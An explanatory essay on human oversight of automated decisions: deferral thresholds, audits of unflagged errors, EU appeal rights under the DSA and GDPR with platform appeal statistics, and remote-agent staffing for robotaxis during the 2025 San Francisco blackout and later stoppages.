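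Research on learning to defer replaces the constant with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on each type of case. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of error on each of two posts. One is a joke in local slang, which ordinary reviewers misjudge 30% of the time, and the other is a medical photograph, which they misjudge 3% of the time. With the same $2 and $200 as before, the threshold for review is 31% for the joke and 4% for the photograph. The photograph should go to an ordinary reviewer and the joke should not, because 10% is above the photograph's threshold but below the joke's.

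In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to account for the person who would receive the deferred cases. This training can also focus the model on the cases it will keep. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag presented a training method that approaches the best possible division of work between model and person, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

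Later tests are promising. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues used past cases to learn the scores at which doctors were more reliable than the software. Compared with the usual practice of two readers and arbitration, their system cut false positives by 25% and doctors' workload by 66% on mammograms from a British screening programme, without missing more cancers. But the doctors' readings were already on file, so the test could not show how doctors would perform if they saw only the referred scans.

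Choosing which cases go to a person is harder when some errors cost more than others and staff can review only a limited number of cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) accounted for both in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, and reduced the cost of errors in fraud detection by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, they used simulated fraud analysts, and real analysts get tired and change their habits.

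All these methods need records of what reviewers decided and whether they were right. A hospital may learn from a biopsy whether a patient had cancer. A platform reviewing a political joke has no such test, so it has to use specialists' judgement as the standard, and any mistakes the specialists share will go into the model. An organisation with few such records would do better with the simple rule and a separate error rate for each broad category of case.

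### What can trigger a referral

A machine's own estimate of its uncertainty is only one possible trigger.

| Trigger | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's uncertainty | Its scores match its real error rate | It never refers a confident mistake |
| High stakes | Someone can predict the loss in advance | The harm may come before the trigger |
| A fixed category | The subject is nearly always hard, or the law requires a person | Easy cases can fill the queue |
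| A user report | Users know something the software doesn't | People can report in bad faith |
| Disagreement with a second model | The two models make different mistakes | Both may be wrong in the same way |

High stakes are easy to recognise once a post has spread. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes ads going back for review after they reach certain numbers of impressions (times shown on a screen). In the second half of 2025, the company removed 2,044 ads in the EU for misinformation, which averaged about 550 impressions each. The 21 removed in Latvia averaged about 6,100. A review triggered by views happens only after people have seen the post, so expected reach is a better trigger where a platform can estimate it. For example, a platform could review a post from an account with ten million followers before it goes live.

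Fixed categories can also keep cases away from people. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* that platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material mainly by matching it against known files, while hateful content may need both software and reviewers. TikTok similarly compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Nobody has to look at those images again, which also matters for moderators' wellbeing.

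A category based on the account, like cross-check, is simple to apply but gives some users better service than others. Any category works only if the machine can recognise the cases that belong to it. If the rule is that every school bus question goes to a person, the software won't refer a bus that it mistakes for a lorry.

User reports can supply knowledge the machine may lack, such as a local meaning or the real source of a clip, but they are only useful as a trigger if the organisation uses that knowledge. Two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's elections in October 2024, a post with an allegedly manipulated audio clip drew more than 200,000 views. Some viewers reported it, but Meta cited an internal classifier score and did not label the clip as AI-generated, according to The National (2025). Reports add almost nothing if the organisation handles them using the same score that missed the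 problem.

People can also organise to report someone they dislike. TikTok has dismissed claims about "mass-reporting services" as anecdotal, and says it checks each reported video against its rules. Checking each video is the right principle whether or not such services work. A hundred reports can be a good reason to look at a video soon, but the number of reports should not decide whether it is removed.

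A second model is cheaper than a second person, but its value depends almost entirely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time and the organisation refers every case on which they disagree to a person. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of cases and are both wrong on 0.25%, which leaves 2,500 undetected errors per million cases. If each model shares half its errors with the other, the undetected errors rise to 25,000 per million. Two models trained on similar data may well be closer to 25,000, so the organisation has to measure the overlap on cases with known answers.

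Using several triggers together catches more errors but makes the queue longer. If reviewers can't take every case, the organisation should rank them by expected saving, which is *pL* − *r* − *hL*. An ordinary reviewer saves an average of $7 on a case with a 50% chance of machine error and $20 at stake, but $148 on a case with an 8% chance of error and $5,000 at stake. A queue that puts the most uncertain cases first would wrongly put the $20 case ahead of the $5,000 one.

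### Audit the cases nobody referred

An error goes unnoticed if the machine is confidently wrong, the stakes look ordinary, the case fits no category that requires review, no user complains and a second model agrees. Lowering the threshold for review can't catch the error if the machine's estimated chance of being wrong is near zero. Someone therefore has to check cases that nothing has flagged.

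Published accuracy figures can hide these failures. In the EU reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, Facebook listed its automated moderation as 100% accurate, apparently after rounding, but with a recall of 52%. Recall is the share of violating content that the system catches. Both figures can be true because violations are rare. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and a filter catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two harmless posts. The filter misses 48 of the 100 violations, but it makes only 50 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.995%.

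TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, which is also the share of violating content it said its software handled without human review. The company may have counted only violations that its software or a person eventually found. If so, a harmful video that both missed would not lower the figure. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which may reflect an unusual definition. Outsiders can't use these figures to compare how much the platforms miss.

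A random audit avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error first. An auditor picks random cases that the system decided without human review and has people decide them afresh. Suppose they find no errors in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of that result is (1 − *q*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, so the system could still be making about 3,000 errors per million cases.

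The shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. The auditor would need 30,000 cases without an error to bring the bound down to 100 errors per million, which would cost $60,000 at $2 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on *L*. At $200 an error, 3,000 errors cost $600,000, so an audit that leads to a repair could quickly save more than it costs. If an error can kill someone, even 100 per million may be far too many, and proving a much lower rate by sampling alone soon becomes impractical.

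An audit also helps estimate what share of errors the triggers catch. Suppose a platform refers 10,000 of a million decisions to reviewers, who find 900 machine errors among them. An auditor then checks 5,000 of the other 990,000 decisions and finds five errors, which suggests about 990 in the whole group. The triggers would then be catching only about 48% of the errors, though the reviewers may feel they are catching nearly everything. Because the audit found only five errors, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 28% to 74%. Even at 74%, about a quarter of the errors would never reach a reviewer.

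Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor with a 5% error rate would wrongly dispute about 50 of 1,000 correct decisions, making it hard to spot the one real error expected if the machine's error rate is 0.1%. Specialists should therefore settle every disagreement. At $40 each, settling 50 disputes adds $2,000 to the $2,000 cost of the first readings. Auditors can also miss errors, particularly because errors are rare in a random sample. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did in the clinic, finding no errors in a sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 4,300 errors per million instead of 3,000.

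The audit has to cover posts the software left up as well as those it removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. This figure is useful, but checking removals can't reveal a threat that the software left up. To track violations that stay up, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules.

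Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views rather than posts, so a post that a million people saw is far more likely to be sampled than one that ten people saw. This works well if harm grows with the audience, but poorly for finding private threats, where a single reader may be the victim, so an auditor should also draw a separate sample from messages and small accounts. TikTok lists random sampling as one of its reasons for reviewing ads that are already running. A platform has to keep drawing new samples because new slang or a software update can create errors that last month's sample could not have contained.

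## Let affected people ask for a human decision

A random audit can find errors that nothing has flagged, but the auditor usually works from the same record as the machine. The affected person may know something that isn't in the record. If a platform suspends an account for sending spam, the owner may know that someone else had the password. The owner also has a strong reason to look closely at this one case among millions.

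An appeal is an affected person's request to have a decision reviewed. In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules, so anyone who looked carefully could have seen the mistake. In its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, says it recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

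People can also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. The Slovak association digiQ sent the centre Slovak-language hate speech that the platforms' filters had mostly missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review. These failures went unnoticed until someone who read Slovak complained.

### The route in the European Union

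The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their decisions and lets users challenge them. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets out these steps:

1. **Reasons.** The platform tells the user what it has restricted, which facts and which rule or law it relied on, whether it used software, and how to challenge the decision. It must do this even when it only shows a post to fewer people, which the user might never notice.
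2. **Internal complaint.** The user can complain online, free of charge, for at least six months after learning of the decision. So can a person whose report the platform rejected. If the complaint gives good enough grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give reasons for its answer.
3. **Out-of-court body.** The user can take the dispute to any body that a national regulator has certified for such cases, for free or for a nominal fee. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the case is highly complex. Its decision does not bind the platform.

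The user can skip the internal complaint and can go to court at any stage. Small companies are exempt from the second and third steps unless their platforms are very large.

People also have to be able to find the forms. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks. It used to take 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

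### What the law requires of staff

Under Article 20 of the DSA, "appropriately qualified" staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave those decisions entirely to software. The article doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or clearly require a person to read every complaint.

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the Digital Services Act does not require staff to review individual complaints. They point out that the Act's introductory text calls for human review of complaint "systems", so staff could supervise the system as a whole. This reading is plausible, but Article 20 itself applies the supervision to decisions, so a platform whose staff never looked at individual complaints would be in a weaker legal position.

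Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers fewer kinds of decision but is more explicit about the person. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it.

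| | DSA, Article 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Restricting posts, accounts or earnings, or refusing to act on a report | Decisions by software alone that affect someone significantly |
| Does it matter who decided first? | No, it covers decisions by people and by software | Yes, it covers only software |
| What the person can do | Complain for free and get a reasoned answer | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
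| Role of staff | Supervise decisions on complaints | Intervene in the person's case |

The GDPR's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* guarantees the rights in the last column when the exception is consent or a contract. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

An account ban that cuts off someone's income could well count as a significant effect, while hiding one comment probably would not. The boundary is still unclear. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, does not rule out that choosing which posts to show someone could be a "decision" under Article 22 if the consequences are serious.

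Under PANELFIT's guidelines on human intervention, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data. Someone who can only confirm the software's decision does not meet that standard.

### How many people appeal, and what happens

In about two years, users contested 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

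Far fewer people take a dispute to an outside body than complain to the platform itself. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million internal complaints, while users submitted 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies.

Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had decided 10,285 of them. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days.

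| What the user disputed | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those cases | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | About 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

In a default decision, the user formally wins, but nobody independent has looked at the case, so the decision does not establish whether the platform was right. The centre says that some platforms claim they can't find the content, and that others send something of little use, such as the short biography on the user's profile. Some argue that the DSA does not cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre disputes.

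These defaults can distort the totals. The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review, but counting defaults as defeats for the platform would raise the figure to 88%. Defaults may also explain a jump in the official data. The Commission reported that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, while Maynard found that 85.5% went against the platforms in the second half. The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and nearly all of those end in default.

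Demand is still growing. The centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

### What a reversal rate can show

Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". That is tempting but wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. The two platforms in this invented example have identical appeal records:

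| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 600 | 600 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| **Share of all decisions that are wrong** | **2%** | **40%** |

On platform A, 30% of the people it wronged appeal, compared with 1.4% of the people it treated correctly. On platform B, only 1.5% of the people it wronged appeal, compared with 2.3% of the people it treated correctly. Platform B's pattern could occur if ordinary users give up while professional spammers contest every removal.

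The general relationship, if reviewers always decide appeals correctly, is:

share of appeals that succeed = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

Here *e* is the error rate across all decisions, *w* is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *c* is the share of correct decisions they appeal. The reversal rate equals the error rate only when *w* and *c* are the same. It is higher than the error rate when wronged people are more likely to appeal than others, as is probably usual, and lower when they are less likely to. A low number of appeals is not enough to tell which is true.

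Real reviewers also make mistakes, and the rate depends on how strict they are. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, and TikTok did so in 46.2%. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes better first decisions, receives more hopeless complaints, or has reviewers who are too reluctant to disagree. The shopping site SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints, perhaps because sellers can often supply a missing document, but the figures don't include the reasons for reversals.

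The success rate of appeals also depends on how they are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 3,255 user appeals and rejected 2,960, with another 1,441 duplicates. The rate is 43% with the duplicates and 52% without them.

Reversals are still useful as a count of confirmed errors. If most of the 50 million reversals were right, users helped the platforms correct tens of millions of mistakes. But reversals don't include errors that nobody appealed, such as 1,400 of the 2,000 on platform A, so the company still needs a random audit.

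Changes in appeals over time can also point to a fault. If appeals about one rule double right after a software update and more of them succeed, engineers should check the update. A high success rate for one type of case can point to a fault too. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, which suggests that those rules or the software enforcing them need attention. But users chose which removals to dispute, so 65% can't be taken as the error rate for all such removals.

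### What a service post needs

A train attendant can see that a passenger is sick and help. Someone who answers appeals also has a service role, but may only be able to fill in a form, follow a script and apologise. Politeness helps, but that person also needs the authority to act on appeals.

The reviewer must be able to see the whole case: the post, its context, the rule, the reason for the decision and the user's explanation. Meta, for example, sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, so the centre's qualified reviewers could do nothing useful with the rest.

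The person also needs the power to change the outcome. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech cases brought by three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Its decisions aren't binding, for the good reason that critics feared binding ones would create a private court system. That reason doesn't apply inside a company, so an employee who hears appeals should be able to restore a post or an account directly, with a second signature for the riskiest cases.

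A deadline matters because a correct answer can come too late. The centre takes 65 days on average, so someone who earns a living from a suspended account could lose two months' income before winning. The DSA requires platforms to handle internal complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no number of days. A company could set its own limits based on how much harm a delay would do, such as one day for an account that provides someone's income and two weeks for a hidden comment. It also has to decide in advance what happens if it misses the limit, because it could reasonably restore a holiday photo automatically but not a possible death threat.

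Finally, the reviewer needs a way to tell engineers and rule-writers about the error, or the machine will repeat it. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 500 posts a week because it misreads one slang word, and 50 of the users appeal. If the reviewer only restores those 50 posts, the other 450 stay down and the filter makes the same mistake the next week. Reporting the pattern can get the filter repaired and all the earlier removals checked. Griffin and Stallman suggest that after a wrongful account ban, the supervisor should also correct the labels on the training examples that contributed to it.

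### Cost, abuse and careless reviews

The most obvious objection is the cost of human review. The 165 million complaints average about 226,000 a day. Griffin and Stallman argue that having a person review each one is impractical, and that giving badly paid moderators more work would lead to more rubber-stamping. They propose a smaller, better-trained staff who would study representative samples of decisions and use them to improve the system. They would keep real human contact for people who lose a whole account, with exceptions such as spam.

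At two minutes each, 165 million reviews would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,700 full-time staff for two years if each works 1,600 hours a year. At five minutes each, they would take about 4,300 staff. Covering many languages and busy periods would take more people, but the total would still be plausible for some of the world's largest companies. Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Griffin and Stallman.

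Money spent on checking samples may still prevent more errors than money spent on individual complaints. But sampling doesn't help a person whose case isn't in the sample, and it doesn't use the new facts that people put in their appeals. It would be sensible for a person to read every appeal about a lost account and every appeal that adds information the first decision lacked. Software could sort the rest, and staff could check samples of its answers.

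Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, who work with a group of online platforms, object in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026) that all eleven of the EU's certified out-of-court dispute bodies are free for users, while platforms pay even when they win. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which the option of outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. But users in the experiment paid a significant fee, refunded only if they won, and the outside decisions were binding. The EU system has neither feature, so the experiment is weak evidence for it.

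A refundable fee would discourage hopeless cases, but also people who are short of money or unsure of the rules. Bodies that compete for users are unlikely to charge one anyway. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. Competition could also tempt a body to side with users to attract more of them. The DSA bans linking members' pay to outcomes, which reduces that temptation, but the body itself can still earn more by attracting more cases. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published by the European Commission in November 2026, lists fees among five problem areas, along with missing case information and decisions that platforms don't carry out.

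Some people will also abuse the complaint system. The DSA requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and an assessment of the individual case. A complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that without any real analysis, so losing an appeal doesn't by itself show that the complaint was manifestly unfounded.

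Platforms used this power to impose about 1.65 million suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of them, roughly one for every five complaints it reported. YouTube may be receiving many automated junk complaints, or it may be silencing people with real grievances. Someone independent should check a sample of its suspensions, because people who are wrongly suspended can't report the mistake through the same channel.

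The hardest objection to answer is that human review may be a formality. Reviewers tend to defer to software, especially when they are rushed, and they can meet a quota by clicking "uphold" without reading the case carefully. To guard against this, a company can have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. It can also have specialists decide a random sample of rejected appeals afresh. If the specialists would have granted 20 out of 100, the company is turning away many people who were right, whatever its overall reversal rate.

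## Staff for the day when many requests arrive at once

A robotaxi company has to staff for its worst hour as well as its average one, because a car stopped at a junction needs an answer within seconds or minutes, whereas a reviewer who falls behind on appeals can leave most of them until the next day. On 20 December 2025 in San Francisco, Waymo's cars made more requests than its agents could answer promptly.

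### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side. The table combines the two.

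| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars handle them without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
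| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so cases, people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops caused by congestion or another stationary vehicle, as well as those caused by dark signals. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

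The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove off counts the same as one that waited two minutes. The city has asked for the durations and locations, which Waymo treats as confidential.

Waymo's phone line for the emergency services also became overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

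Even including the time on hold, those 31 calls would have kept one person busy for only about half of the five hours. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered them quickly, unless many other callers were using the line. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

### How many agents a normal hour needs

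Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests, so the rest of this example is assumed. Suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each makes one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. That is 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 50 agents busy on average.

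The other 20 agents are there because requests arrive unevenly. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait. Let *n* be the number of agents and *a* the average number needed, here 70 and 50. Then:

*S* = the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1

*F* = (*a*^*n* / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)

**chance of waiting = *F* / (*S* + *F*)**

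*S* represents the situations in which at least one agent is free, and *F* those in which every agent is busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that any agent can take any request. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of 1 / (*n* − *a*) minutes.

| Requests an hour | Agents needed on average | Share that wait | Average wait for those that wait |
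|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 3,300 | 55 | 3% | 4 seconds |
| 3,900 | 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| Above 4,200 | More than 70 | Nearly all, before long | Keeps growing |

When requests rise 30%, from 3,000 to 3,900 an hour, the share that have to wait rises from one in 200 to nearly half, although the waits are still short. The 70 agents can handle at most 4,200 requests an hour. If 6,000 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 1,800 an hour, and a request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits about 26 minutes.

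### Why the average ratio misleads

When requests are independent and an average of 50 agents are needed at a time, the number needed usually stays within about 7 of that average, since 7 is roughly the square root of 50. Seventy agents should be enough under those conditions, but not in a blackout, when a single cause can lead hundreds of cars to request help at once.

Suppose all 829 cars from the San Francisco case are in the blackout area at once, while the other 2,171 still make one request an hour each. The 70 agents have time for another 2,029 requests an hour. The cars in the blackout would use up that time if each made a request about every 25 minutes, and a car driving through a district without traffic lights could easily make them more often. The agents could therefore be overloaded even though the ratio is still 43 vehicles per agent, the same as the day before.

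A better planning figure is the number of vehicles one event can affect, multiplied by the number of requests each would make. If a company doubles its fleet in one city and doubles its agents, the ratio stays the same, but a blackout there produces twice as many extra requests.

The 26-minute wait is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request, so requests slow down as more cars stop. For the total to reach 6,000 an hour, each of the 829 cars has to make about 4.6 requests an hour while moving. If agents take requests in order of arrival, the queue levels off at a wait of about 8 minutes. By then, about 330 of the 829 cars are standing still, along with about 270 cars elsewhere that need the same agents.

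The queue therefore stops growing only because so many cars have stopped driving. The backlog could be worse on real streets than in this calculation, because a stopped car can block others, which then need help too.

### Ways to handle a surge

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has responded to the blackout by changing both its operations and its software.

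| Measure | What it does | Main weakness | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | Answers more requests | Costly, or slow to arrive | Would not say when it would add capacity |
| Priority rules | Deals with the most harmful stops first | The total work stays the same | Adopted |
| One answer for a whole area | Removes repeated questions | A mistake affects every car there | Adopted |
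| Early alarm | Starts the other measures sooner | Achieves nothing alone | Adopted |
| Fewer questions | Cuts the load every day | Removes a check | Said it was refining its rules |
| Suspending service | Stops new trips | Cars on the road still have to park | Used on the day |

Keeping up with 6,000 requests an hour takes more than 100 agents. With 110, about a quarter of requests would wait, for an average of 6 seconds. But filling 40 extra posts around the clock takes about 220 employees if each works 1,600 hours a year, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

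A company could instead train people in other jobs to help during a surge. If 40 of them start after half an hour, 900 requests will be waiting, and the enlarged team will need another hour and a half to clear them. If an alarm brings them in after five minutes, 150 requests will be waiting, and the team can clear them in 15 minutes. These figures ignore the slowdown from stopped cars.

Waymo now has an alarm that responds to sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such a surge should be easy to detect, because in the example the normal rate is about 50 requests a minute and the surge is 100, far outside the usual variation. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, so the alarm needs to go to someone who can make that decision straight away.

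Priority rules matter most when cars block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith notes that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, and that a system which treats each car separately may struggle to clear them. If five cars are in a line, answering the last one first doesn't help because it is still blocked, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can move. Smith also suggests that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have. He presents this as speculation, but the county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo told a city hearing in March it had created a triage-type system for operational problems.

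When many requests from one area share a cause, a single answer can cover them all. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. If this removed 80% of the extra 3,000 requests in the example, the total would fall to 3,600 an hour. With no extra staff, about 15% of those requests would wait, for 6 seconds on average.

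A mistake in a regional message can reach every car at once. Some signals in a blackout area may still work, and police may be directing traffic by hand at other junctions. The safest regional message gives the reason the signals are dark and leaves each car to check the junction for itself. A company could also try the message on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

Whether the cars should ask fewer questions in general is harder to judge. Waymo says it chose its confirmation rules out of caution during its early deployment, and that they no longer suit a fleet of its current size. That is reasonable if agents almost always agreed with the car, but the company hasn't published how often they did.

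As a compromise, the cars could refer fewer cases when the queue is long. This follows from the earlier rule for referring a case, *p* > *r*/*L* + *h*, because in a surge the cost of a review, *r*, includes the delay each referral causes everyone else in the queue. In the earlier example with a $200 error, adding $20 of delay to each referral raises the threshold from 6% to 16%. Where an error could kill someone, *L* is so large that the delay should barely change the threshold.

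Suspending service takes time to work. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, probably in part because the cars still had to get through the same dark junctions to park or reach a depot. A company therefore has to suspend service while its agents can still keep up, but the suspension also takes transport away from people who may need it in an emergency.

### Other mass stoppages in 2026

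On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The Republic reported that one passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Another needed half an hour to reach customer support, according to ForkLog.

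Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Tongji University professor quoted in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* thought the simultaneous stop pointed to a communication breakdown. If the link to the cars had failed, extra remote agents could not have helped, and Baidu would have needed people on the street. If it had 20 crews and each needed 30 minutes per car, reaching 100 cars would take two and a half hours.

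China then suspended new licences for cars that drive without human supervision and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also stopped other companies from expanding.

In San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show. According to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. The cars had too little charge, and there were too few tow trucks. The date of the fireworks was known, so Waymo could have kept more cars away or charged them enough for a long delay.

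Waymo had more warning of the storm that flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The smaller fleet probably limited the trouble, but Waymo would not have time to reduce it before an earthquake or a substation fire.

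An event that causes many requests at once can also overload the people outside the company who might otherwise help. During the blackout, San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual, and calls to 911 rose by about 40%. First responders still moved several Waymo cars. The city and Waymo agree that this shouldn't be first responders' job.

### Staffing ratios, response times and drills

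At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet, although it had published worldwide figures for agents and vehicles two weeks earlier. SB 1246, a bill by California Senator Cortese, would require companies carrying passengers to keep to a set ratio for their remote staff, according to the Legislature's analysis.

A fixed ratio of agents to vehicles is easy to check, and a strict one would provide more spare capacity. At one agent for every 20 vehicles, the 3,000-vehicle fleet would have 150 agents, enough for the 6,000 requests an hour in the example. But a company whose cars rarely need help would have to meet the same ratio as one whose cars stop at every dark signal. Companies would also have less reason to reduce unnecessary requests, because they still couldn't employ fewer agents.

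Since 1 July, California's new rules have required staff who know the vehicle's situation to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This deals directly with the 53-minute call, but a company could meet the standard while taking much longer to answer requests from its own cars. While the rules were still in draft, SFMTA noted that they did not require companies to report how many calls met the limit, and asked for monthly reports.

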